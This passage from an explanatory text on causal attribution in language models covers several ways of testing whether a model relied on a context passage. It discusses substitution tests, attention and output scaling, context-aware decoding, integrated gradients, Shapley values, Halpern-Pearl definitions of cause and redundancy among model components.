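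More recent models follow a false sentence much more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions. In a second condition, the model first answered from memory, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and supplied the sentence. In a further test on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models which source to use. The table shows how often they gave the false answer:

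| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The first column is less dramatic than it looks because the models often had no correct memory to override. Without the false sentence, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. The subject's fame made little difference in that column except for Llama, but it mattered in the second condition, where the model had already given an answer. There, Claude gave the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most famous ones.

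In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document's was wrong. Claude Opus, also from 2024, did so 31% of the time. Both adopted the false value less often the further it was from the truth. Longpre and colleagues had seen something similar with nonsensical replacements. When they replaced a number with a name or place, T5 went back to the original answer on at least 83% of familiar questions.

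The text around a false claim also affects how often a model repeats it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 of their models gave the false answer more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Any report of a flip rate should therefore describe the replacement's plausibility and style, along with the prompt.

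### Words that gain from being mentioned

Changing 40 to 60 also puts 60 into the context, and this alone makes a model more likely to write 60. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B is more likely to complete "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Asia" when the prompt starts with "Japan is in Asia" or just the word "Asia".

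Even random words such as "Promotion" became more probable in all five models tested. Their probabilities usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and could rise 10- to 100-fold. A word that starts at 0.0001 reaches only 0.01 after a hundredfold increase, so entrainment will seldom produce a flip alone, but it could decide between two doses with similar probabilities.

The questions in this experiment were about a different subject from the inserted sentence, so the sentence didn't contradict the right answer. False sentences still had a larger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia". Niu and colleagues found 36 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads that were largely responsible for the effect in questions about capital cities. With a distracting sentence in the context, the distracting word was on average the model's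 38th most likely next token. Switching off those heads moved it down to about 1,290th, while the right answer stayed first.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with size in Cerebras-GPT, an older family of models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured the boost in logits, which here are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

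| Inserted text | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the subject of the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

A boost of 1.97 multiplies a word's probability by about seven relative to a word whose score stays the same. Larger models were less influenced by false statements but more likely to repeat random words. Both trends had the same direction in the Pythia family. The false statements contradicted the right answer, so the first row combines the effect of entrainment with that of the claim itself. It's also unclear how far the trends extend to today's much larger models, which are trained much further after learning to predict text.

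To control for entrainment, a researcher needs a passage that mentions the new answer without supporting it:

effect of the content = P("60 mg" | leaflet gives 60 mg as the maximum) − P("60 mg" | leaflet mentions 60 mg in another role)

The second leaflet might give 40 mg as the maximum dose and mention that patients in an early trial took 60 mg. If the model's probability of answering "60 mg" drops from 0.85 with the first leaflet to 0.04 with the second, the mere mention of 60 mg explains little of the drop.

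This control matters because a model may give an answer merely because the context mentions it. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer, yet models often still gave an answer mentioned in them. Fouilhé and colleagues tested negation, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". In the smallest Pythia model they tested, adding "not" hardly changed how often the model preferred the mentioned city. In Pythia-12B, it lowered that rate by 42 percentage points. If the small model switched its answer to "London", that would be poor evidence that it had used the sentence's meaning.

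Another solution is to ask a question whose answer doesn't appear in the passage. If the tablets contain 20 mg each, the researcher can ask how many a patient may take per day. The answer should be two with the original leaflet and three with the altered one, so a model that only repeats "60" gives neither.

### Does a false leaflet test the true one?

The main objection to substitution is that it introduces a conflict. The original leaflet matches what the model learned about the drug in training, while the altered one contradicts it. An answer of "60 mg" shows that the model follows the leaflet when it conflicts with that training, but may not show whether the model relied on the leaflet when the two matched.

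Imagine three models, all of which remember the dose as 40 mg:

| Model | How it answers | No leaflet | 40 mg leaflet | 60 mg leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copies the leaflet's dose if there is a leaflet | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| B | Uses memory, but copies the leaflet's dose if the two differ | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| C | Copies the leaflet's dose if it is within 20% of the remembered one, otherwise uses memory | 40 | 40 | 40 |

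With the true leaflet, A and C copy the dose and B takes it from memory. The substitution test instead groups A with B, because both change their answers and C doesn't. A smaller change, such as 45 mg, would reveal C's use of the leaflet. But no replacement dose can distinguish A from B, because they give the same answer to every leaflet. Interchanging the leaflet's internal values wouldn't distinguish them either if it introduced the 60 mg dose before B compared the two doses, so the researcher would have to intervene after that comparison.

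Real models aren't this simple, but experiments support the worry that flip rates measure persuadability. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge instead of the document reduced the flip rate from 100% to 6%, although the document contained the same false sentence. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 ignored altered passages more often when they had trained it with less relevant passages, so the flip rate partly reflected how useful passages had been in training.

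Whether a model accepts substituted content also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes research using a "coherent persuasion score", which found that models were harder to persuade about changeable or disputed facts. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than its popularity did. By contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that for mostly stable facts about films, books and the like, popularity predicted resistance, but how often editors had revised the subject's entry in an online database didn't. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that a system facing such conflicts needs a prior, an estimate of how likely the document is to be right. If models use something like a prior, a flip rate depends on it as well as on whether the model read the passage.

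Defenders of substitution can answer this objection by treating causal claims as contrastive. The test supports the claim that "40 mg" rather than "60 mg" in the leaflet caused the answer 40 rather than 60. That claim is true of both A and B, and it doesn't imply that either model copied the dose from the true leaflet. On this view, the test result is correct but addresses a different question from the objector's.

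This seems right, but it gives up the unqualified view that a model relied on a passage whenever its answer would have changed to match a different one. The narrower claim is still what a pharmacist needs when checking whether a misprint in the leaflet would reach patients, since A and B would both repeat the misprint. It is less useful to someone investigating where the dose in a past answer came from.

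The objection has less force when the original passage already conflicts with the model's memory. GPT-4o's memorized dose for olanzapine was 20 mg, and the document gave 30 mg. Changing the document to 20 mg would remove a conflict instead of creating one. If the model's answer then changed from 30 to 20, the reason could hardly be that a false document had overridden its memory.

With familiar facts, replacing everything the model might recognise can avoid the conflict. *MemoReason* replaces the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions, with 1,200 questions about them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the invented ones. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. They attribute the dip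 to conflict between the altered text and what the models remembered about the remaining familiar names.

When the nine tested models failed a reasoning question about an invented document, they gave the answer from the real document only 1% to 3% of the time. This is good evidence that they weren't reciting stored answers to those questions. It is weaker evidence that they don't recite answers when given the real documents, because an invented name gives a model little reason to recall the original. A leaflet for an invented drug has the same limit. Both A and B would copy its dose, since B would have no memory to use, so the test wouldn't show which of them had copied the dose of the familiar drug.

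## Scaling the passage's influence

Scaling keeps the passage in the context and varies how strongly it influences the model. On this view, reliance is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it is a curve that plots the probability of the answer against the strength of the passage's influence. Comparing that probability with and without the passage gives only two points on the curve.

### Lewis on influence

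The philosophical basis is David Lewis's later theory of causation, set out in *Causation as Influence* (2000), which considers how changes to a cause would affect whether, when and how its effect occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, in much the same way. But if she had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have shattered differently, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Lewis concludes that Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than Billy's.

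In Lewis's theory, C influences E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C (C₁, C₂ and so on) would have led to alterations of E (E₁, E₂ and so on), at least some of which differ. Removing C completely can be one of these alterations, but it needn't be. Lewis confined the theory to deterministic laws. It still applies to a language model if we treat the next-token probabilities as the effect, because the context fixes them exactly even when the choice of token is random.

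Influence comes in degrees. It depends on how many alterations of the cause make a difference to the effect, how far those alterations are from what actually happened, and how much the effects differ. Almost everything has a little influence. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner influences the time and manner of death. Similarly, a comma in a prompt probably shifts every probability the model assigns slightly. Lewis thinks we can usually neglect such differences, as we call a box empty when it contains some dust.

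The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder objection, that Billy's throw also influences the shattering if we allow alterations in which he throws before Suzy. Lewis has to call those alterations too distant, but he gives no measure of distance. A multiplier on a passage's strength provides a measure, but only for changes in strength. Changing 40 mg to 60 mg also alters the leaflet, and in the first chapter's example it affected the answer far more than halving the attention did. So Lewis's theory supports measuring curves but gives no reason to prefer changes in strength to changes in content.

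### Attention scaling

An attention head computes a raw score z(j) for each token it can read. It turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

weight of token j = e^z(j) / Σ e^z(k)

Let A be the passage's share of the weight and B the share of everything else, so that A + B = 1. Now multiply the unnormalised weight e^z(j) of every token in the passage by s. The passage's part of the total becomes sA, the rest is still B, and dividing by the new total gives

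new share = sA / (sA + B)

In practice, researchers add a constant c to the passage's raw scores. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, point out that this multiplies the unnormalised weights by e^c, so c = log s. For a head that normally gives the passage a fifth of its attention, the results are:

| Multiplier s | Added to raw scores | Passage's share | Share of everything else | Passage's share relative to normal |
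|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Doubling the multiplier doesn't double the passage's share, and any share the passage gains comes from the rest of the context. Halving the passage's weight gives the same share as doubling the total weight of everything else, so the part of the curve below s = 1 gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer adds more documents that compete for attention.

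The calculation holds for one head. Other heads start from different values of A, and a change in an early layer alters the raw scores in later ones, so a single value of s produces different shares across the model.

The context's share of attention measures the intervention rather than its effect on the answer. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for reducing made-up claims, defines a head's "context reliance" as the log of the ratio of the context's share to the remaining share. If a researcher scales the context by s, this score rises by exactly log s, whether or not the answer changes.

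A large boost can also make the model ignore the rest of the prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to sound sad and asked it how it defines art. When they used one method to boost attention to the instruction, the model answered the question mournfully at a moderate setting. At twice that setting, it wrote only about its sadness instead of answering.

### Scaling a component's output

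A researcher can instead scale what a component passes on to the rest of the model. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, compute an attention head's output twice, once normally and once with certain attention weights blocked, and combine the two:

scaled output = blocked output + m · (normal output − blocked output)

A multiplier m (α in the paper) of 0 gives the blocked output, and 1 gives the normal output. The experiments used values from 0 to 3, and also 5 when the models wrote out answers.

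Their prompts ask, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a white American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, given equal experience, or whether either would do. They take no position on which answer is desirable. In each of eight models they found two or three heads that help link a cultural item to the related identity, and they scaled only the attention between the two. The outcome was how far the presence of the related identity moved the model away from "either". For the four models trained to follow instructions, that effect changed as follows, relative to normal:

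| m | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23% | −13% | −16% | −12% |
| 0.5 | −9% | −5% | −5% | −6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +8% | +5% | +2% | +8% |
| 3 | +9% | +7% | −2% | +11% |

In Mistral the effect rose by 23 points from m = 0 to 1, by 8 from 1 to 2 and by 1 from 2 to 3. A straight line through the first two points would reach +46% at m = 3. Llama's curve turned down. Blocking the same links in random heads from the same layers had almost no effect, so the chosen heads seem to matter. The blocked values may understate their role, because later layers can partly compensate for a missing component.

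At m = 5, the models picked the related identity more often, but they also picked an identity more often on neutral questions, such as those about cryptocurrency trading. Llama's accuracy fell by 5 points on neutral questions and rose by only 2.2 points on cultural ones.

For a single head, let p be the average vector it takes from the passage and r the average from everything else. The normal output is Ap + Br, the blocked output is r, and attention scaling gives r + (new share) · (p − r). This equals output scaling with m = (new share) / A, the last column of the earlier table. Since a share can't exceed 1, attention scaling can't go beyond m = 1/A, which is 5 in that example. Output scaling can go higher, which gives the rest of the context a negative weight that no pattern of attention could produce. For a head that gives the passage half its attention, this happens at any m above 2.

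### Scaling at the output

Context-aware decoding applies the same idea to the model's final scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it because models sometimes ignored a document that contradicted their memory. In their example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the model LLaMA still answers that the country has won two. At each step the method runs the model with the document c and without it, and picks the next token y from

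softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

Here x is the question and the answer so far, and softmax turns the logits, or raw scores, into probabilities. If m = 1 + α, the expression in brackets equals logit(y | x) + m · [logit(y | c, x) − logit(y | x)], which has the same form as Floro and Benedetto's formula. Setting α to −1 gives the model's predictions without the document, and setting it to 0 gives its normal predictions. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for tasks where the document conflicted with the model's memory. On passages altered by Longpre and colleagues' method, LLaMA-30B gave the substituted answer to 9.6% of questions with normal decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding.

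This adds nothing to deletion as a way to measure reliance. With the first chapter's "60 mg" leaflet in the context, the odds of "60 mg" against "40 mg" are 0.85 to 0.08, and without it they are 0.01 to 0.90. The log odds are 2.36 at m = 1 and −4.50 at m = 0, and they follow a straight line in between, so "60 mg" overtakes "40 mg" at about m = 0.66. That crossing point doesn't show how much of the leaflet the model needs, because it is calculated entirely from the two endpoints and the model never processed a half-strength leaflet. Scaling inside the model does require new runs, so the log odds need not follow a straight line there.

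### Proportional effects

If effects were proportional to the dose, we could predict the whole curve from one small change. Several papers from November 2026 are relevant, though their experiments alter internal vectors instead of scaling a document's influence.

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, added vectors to the internal states of three small models reading short sentences. If the effect is proportional to the dose, raising the dose from 0.1 to 0.25 should multiply the effect by 2.5. The measured responses differed from that prediction by between 0.35% and about 3%. A larger edit, with mixed results, removed half of an internal component that represents how two people's attributes are related, as in "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple." In Llama-3.2-1B, the slope at normal strength predicted a change of 3.71 thousandths of a logit in the model's preference for the right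 person's attribute, and the measured change was 3.68. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the predicted change was −2.60 and the measured change was −1.89, more than a quarter smaller.

Shu also found that a slope may not hold for other prompts. The same vector at the same dose raised Qwen's preference for the right attribute when the text named the colours directly, but lowered it when the text used code words such as "crimson" for red.

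Other tests are less strict. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), 70 of 72 doses moved a model's preference between the numbers 17 and 23 in the direction predicted beforehand, and the other two had effects too small to count. A response curve could bend sharply and still pass this test. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) used ten doses from −1 to 2 and checked whether the response rose almost steadily. On a humanities task, the response did so in three of eight runs with one method of choosing where to intervene and in five of eight with another.

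Strong doses can also damage the output. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports a smooth dose-response curve when researchers injected feelings such as gratitude into simulated people. But at the highest dose, the scoring program could read only 72% to 77% of the answers, so the last point on the curve is based only on those answers.

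*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) provides the closest evidence on attention to a text, using a model that fills in hidden words in any order. The researchers compared how well a straight line and the flattening curve a / (a + 0.05) predicted a hidden word's log-probability, where a is the share of attention on the visible words. The curve explained 4.1% and 9.8% of the variation at two levels of masking, slightly more than the line's 3.3% and 8.2%. Neither explains much, and the researchers varied which words were visible, not the attention itself.

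### Flat at full strength

Suppose a leaflet describes an invented drug, and the probability that the model gives the leaflet's dose follows a similar curve in the multiplier:

p(s) = s / (s + 0.05)

| s | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(s) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Blocking the leaflet lowers the probability by 0.95, but halving the weight lowers it by only 0.04, and the slope at s = 1 is about 0.045. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the term "saturation" for this flattening of the output around the actual input. Lewis allows for the same pattern, in which small alterations of a cause all lead to one outcome and only larger ones change it.

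Halving attention to the first chapter's leaflet, which is for a familiar drug, lowered the probability by 0.02, so the effect at half strength is similar for both leaflets. The rest of the curve shows that the model needs the leaflet for the invented drug, though a little attention to it is enough, and hardly needs the one for the familiar drug.

A curve can also show effects that don't appear at either end. For example, a model might decline to give a dose when the leaflet's influence is weak but not zero, so the probability dips in the middle and recovers at s = 0. It would be hard to tell whether such a dip reflects reliance or a reaction to an odd internal state, as with garbled text.

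Setting s to 0 blocks attention to the passage, which is a form of deletion. Varying s does not show whether the model would have followed a leaflet that said 60 mg.

Values above 1 are a weaker guide to what produced an answer, because they describe a model more strongly influenced by the leaflet than it was when it answered. In Shi and colleagues' figures, LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer at double strength but not at normal strength on at least 28% of the altered passages. A developer can learn from a steep curve above 1 that boosting the passage would work, but not that the passage produced the original output.

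### Averaging the slopes

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with saturation by averaging slopes along a path instead of using only the slope at the end. Starting from a baseline input x′, it moves in a straight line to the actual input x and gives feature i the score

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′) dt

F is the model's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the actual input x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

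For one passage with a multiplier from 0 to 1, the average slope is p(1) − p(0), or 0.95 for the invented drug, which two runs of the model would also give. The method is more useful for dividing an effect among several passages. In the King Crimson example, where the model needed both sentences to reach a logit of 4, suppose the logit is 4uv, where u and v are the strengths of the two sentences. When both rise together from 0 to 1, each sentence gets an average slope of 2, so the scores add up to 4, unlike the leave-one-out scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies the rule with the Aumann–Shapley method, originally a way to divide a joint cost.

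However, the amount attributed to each sentence depends on the path. If the researcher scales up the collaboration sentence first and then the album sentence, the first increase has no effect and the album sentence gets all 4. In the reverse order, the collaboration sentence gets all 4. A straight path treats the two alike, which seems fair, but fairness is a reason for choosing a rule, not an experimental finding.

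Averaging also gives much weight to states far from the actual one. On the invented drug's curve, 70% of the total comes from the first tenth of the path, where the leaflet's influence is scaled close to zero. If the model behaves erratically there, the score will also be erratic.

Choosing the starting point, or baseline, again means choosing a counterfactual. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. For the familiar drug, these requirements conflict. An empty context is uninformative, but the model still gives "40 mg" a probability of 0.90. A leaflet with "60 mg" lowers that to 0.08, but the leaflet is informative.

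*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the choice of baseline or path determines which features stand out. In the leaflet example, completeness requires the scores to add up to 0.06 if the path starts from no leaflet, 0.41 if it starts from a garbled one and 0.88 if it starts from one that says 60 mg. These totals are the effects of deletion, corruption and substitution in the first chapter.

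## When two sources would each have been enough

A model can't answer from memory when a question is about an invented device, but it may have a second copy of the fact in its context. Suppose the context contains the manual for the Belcor pump, which doesn't exist, and a service bulletin about the same pump. Both give its maximum pressure as 7 bar. A user asks for the maximum pressure and the model answers "7 bar". In this simplified case, the probability of that answer depends only on which documents are present:

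| In the context | Probability of "7 bar" |
|---|---|
| Manual and bulletin | 1 |
| Manual only | 1 |
| Bulletin only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing the manual alone changes nothing, and neither does removing the bulletin alone, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. But either document by itself raises the probability from 0 to 1, and removing both lowers it by 1. If a source counts as relied on only when its removal changes the answer, the model relied on neither document, although it had nowhere else to get the number. That is hard to accept. (The model's memory can also play the part of the second document, as in the leaflet example.)

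### Duplicates in real documents

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude search for every location of the facts behind 420 benchmark questions, and two people reviewed a sample. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark's makers had marked. For example, pages 7 and 34 of one report each have a chart and a sentence stating that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections.

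The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly with such a copy in its input. They masked either the marked location or every location they had found:

| Model | Answers that survived masking the marked location | Answers that survived masking every known location |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
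| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Each row is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the gap is large in all four. Some answers survived even the second mask, perhaps because the model knew or guessed them, or because the search missed a copy. In control questions whose key fact appeared in only one place, 11% to 33% of the answers survived.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking one location of a fact tests whether that location is necessary, while masking every location tests whether the answer depends on the fact. For the pump, neither document is necessary, but the answer does depend on the fact stated in both, and no combination of masks shows which copy the model read.

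### Shapley values

One way to give redundant sources some credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time. A source's Shapley value is the average, over all possible orders, of how much it adds when its turn comes:

φ(i) = average of [v(earlier sources and i) − v(earlier sources)]

Here v is the probability of the answer given a set of sources. Whichever document comes first, the manual or the bulletin, adds 1 to v, and the other adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each document one half, and the two values add up to the total effect of 1.

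*MaxShapley* (2025), a study of how to credit the sources of AI search answers, notes that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four standard conditions. The values must add up to the total effect, interchangeable sources must get equal values, and a source that never adds anything must get zero. Finally, if we add two games together, each source's value in the combined game must equal the sum of its values in the two games.

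*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, a reasonable method should give both clones the same credit, but leave-one-out fails because when one clone is removed, the other still does the same work. In one redundant workflow, the reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0.

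ContextCite, the method from the deletion chapter that removes random sets of sentences, also gives each pump document one half if we apply it directly to these probabilities. The average probability is 1 with the manual and 0.5 without it, because the bulletin is present half the time. With three copies, the two methods differ: each copy has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a ContextCite score of only 1/4. At least one of the other two copies remains three quarters of the time, so removing a copy lowers the average only from 1 to 3/4.

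A Shapley value of one half doesn't show whether either source would have been enough or both were needed. In the King Crimson example, where the model needed two sentences to answer, each sentence gets half the total effect too. A source's value also shrinks as more sources repeat its information. If ten documents give the pump's pressure, the manual's value falls to 0.1, even if the model reads the manual exactly as before.

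### Overdetermination and preemption

In the previous chapter's example, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. Philosophers call this preemption: one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it otherwise. If both rocks hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle on its own, the shattering is overdetermined.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes three cases of poisoned coffee. In early preemption, a backup assassin would have poisoned the coffee only if the first one hadn't. In late preemption, two people poison it, but one poison kills the victim within an hour, before the slower one can work. In the overdetermined case, two people add identical lethal doses at once. Hitchcock reports that most people regard each poisoner in this last case as a cause of the death, though Lewis claimed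 to have no clear intuition about such cases.

In the pump example, the model might take the number from both documents and combine the two signals, which would be overdetermination. Or one attention head might copy the number from the manual and suppress a second head that would otherwise have copied it from the bulletin. That would be preemption, and most people would then name only the manual as the source. We can't tell which happened by deleting documents, because the table of probabilities is the same in both cases.

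### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern and Pearl test for dependence while holding some other variables at chosen values. Let M be 1 if the manual gives 7 bar, B be 1 if the bulletin does, and A be 1 if the model answers "7 bar". The example then has one equation:

A = M or B

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of that definition. All three require that the cause and the effect both happened and that the cause has no superfluous parts. They differ in which values the other variables may take during the counterfactual test.

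The original definition, from 2001, lets us set variables to values they didn't actually have. If we imagine that the bulletin is missing, the answer depends on the manual. As a safeguard, the definition also requires that with the manual in place, the answer stay the same without the bulletin, even if we reset other variables along the way to their actual values. It does, so the manual is a cause, and by the same argument so is the bulletin.

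The 2005 update tightens the safeguard because of an example in which a prisoner can die in two ways. Either A loads a gun and B fires it, or C loads and fires his own. In fact A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B shot and C didn't. The updated definition requires the death to follow even if we make only some of these changes. If we imagine only that C didn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause. The update doesn't change the verdict on the pump.

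Under Halpern's modified definition, we can hold variables fixed only at their actual values. With the bulletin held in place, removing the manual doesn't change the answer, so the manual isn't a cause by itself. Only removing both documents changes the answer, so the pair is the cause and each document is part of it.

Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a degree of responsibility, which Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give as 1/(k + 1). Here k is the number of other variables that we have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate. For the manual k is 1, because we have to remove the bulletin first, so its responsibility is one half. The table compares the measures with a case in which the model needs both documents:

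| Measure | Either document is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 1 |
| Each document alone | 1 | 0 |
| Removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, each | 1/2 | 1 |
| Original and updated definitions | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified definition | The pair is the cause | Each is a cause |

The modified definition separates the two cases and still gives each redundant document a role, so it seems best suited to a reader who wants to know where an answer came from.

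To represent preemption, we need variables for what happens between the documents and the answer. Let R be 1 if the model copies the number from the manual, and S be 1 if it copies it from the bulletin:

R = M

S = B and not R

A = R or S

With both documents present, R is 1 and S is 0. If we hold S at its actual value of 0 and remove the manual, the answer disappears, so the manual is a cause. The bulletin isn't a cause, because the answer doesn't depend on it whichever variable we hold at its actual value. All three definitions give this result.

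A researcher with access to the model's internals could try the same test by running the model with both documents, recording what the heads that read the bulletin contribute, then blocking the manual and pasting the recorded contributions back in. If the model had been using both documents, those contributions contain the number and the answer should survive. In a case of preemption they don't, and the answer should disappear. The model may never be in such a state on ordinary text, so the warning about unnatural states in the chapter on corruption applies here too.

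Which documents count as causes depends on which variables we include. Suppose we add only N, which is 1 if the bulletin gives the number and the manual doesn't, and write A = M or N. This equation gives the same answers as before for every combination of documents. But if we hold N at its actual value of 0, the answer depends on the manual, so the manual is now the only cause. Halpern considers this an advantage, because our choice of variables shows which details we care about. That defence is weaker for a language model, where we want to know what the network did. N should be in the equations only if something inside the network behaves like N.

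Hitchcock credits Eric Hiddleston with another objection to the earlier definitions. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it. The earlier definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Similarly, they would count an instruction to ignore forum posts as a cause of "7 bar" even if the context contained no forum posts, as long as a misleading post could have changed the answer. The modified definition makes the instruction only part of a cause, together with the absence of a misleading post. Halpern suggests excluding such cases by giving less weight to abnormal scenarios, but a misleading post may be quite normal in a web search.

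### Redundancy inside the model

Mueller argues that the same problem affects research on neural networks. Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour ablate them one at a time and so systematically miss redundant ones. Some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, so these omissions could bias our understanding of how models work.

He answers the objection that effects in neural networks are a matter of degree. In an invented example, either of two neurons alone raises a third neuron's activity to 95% of its maximum, and both together raise it to 99%. Ablating one of the two lowers the third neuron's activity by only 4 percentage points, so a researcher who ignores effects below 5 points would discard both.

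Mueller's main evidence concerns preemption. Earlier work had found "backup heads", attention heads that take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job. It had also found similar compensation between layers, known as the Hydra effect. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to find than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and see which others start to matter. But if the backup is perfect, as with the pump documents, the first ablation has no visible effect either.

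He recommends searching over sets of components, using more varied data, and activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Researchers could develop these methods on toy models with built-in redundancy. But he conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component remains detectable.

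Later evidence is mixed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for connections in GPT-2 small that behave like the "or" in the pump example, using the same kind of name-completion sentences as Zhang and Nanda. Noising tends to miss such connections (as discussed in the chapter on corruption), so the researchers classified a connection as an "or" if only denoising found it. Removing one of these had little effect on the output. The "or" connections into a component came almost exclusively from parts with the same function, whereas "and" connections typically came from parts with different functions. This is good evidence of redundancy, but it comes from a small model and doesn't show whether the parts acted together or some were backups.

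*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a case closer to simultaneous redundancy, in a network with logical operations built into its layers. Many units carried the same grammatical feature at once, and ablating any one of them changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats (units of log-probability). The paper recommends removing the feature from all the units together.

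*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that each of four models used to process whether something is alive, then searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The original circuits scored at least 0.85 on a measure of how well they reproduced the full model's behaviour, while the best replacement in any model scored 0.0004. This makes a complete, separate backup unlikely for that task, though the original circuit could still contain redundant parts.

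### Minimal cores of reasoning

A chain of thought can also contain redundant steps. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, define a minimal core as the smallest set of written steps that preserves the model's answer. They approximate it by repeatedly deleting the step whose removal seems to do the least harm while keeping the answer the same, and they stop when removing any one of the remaining steps would change the answer.

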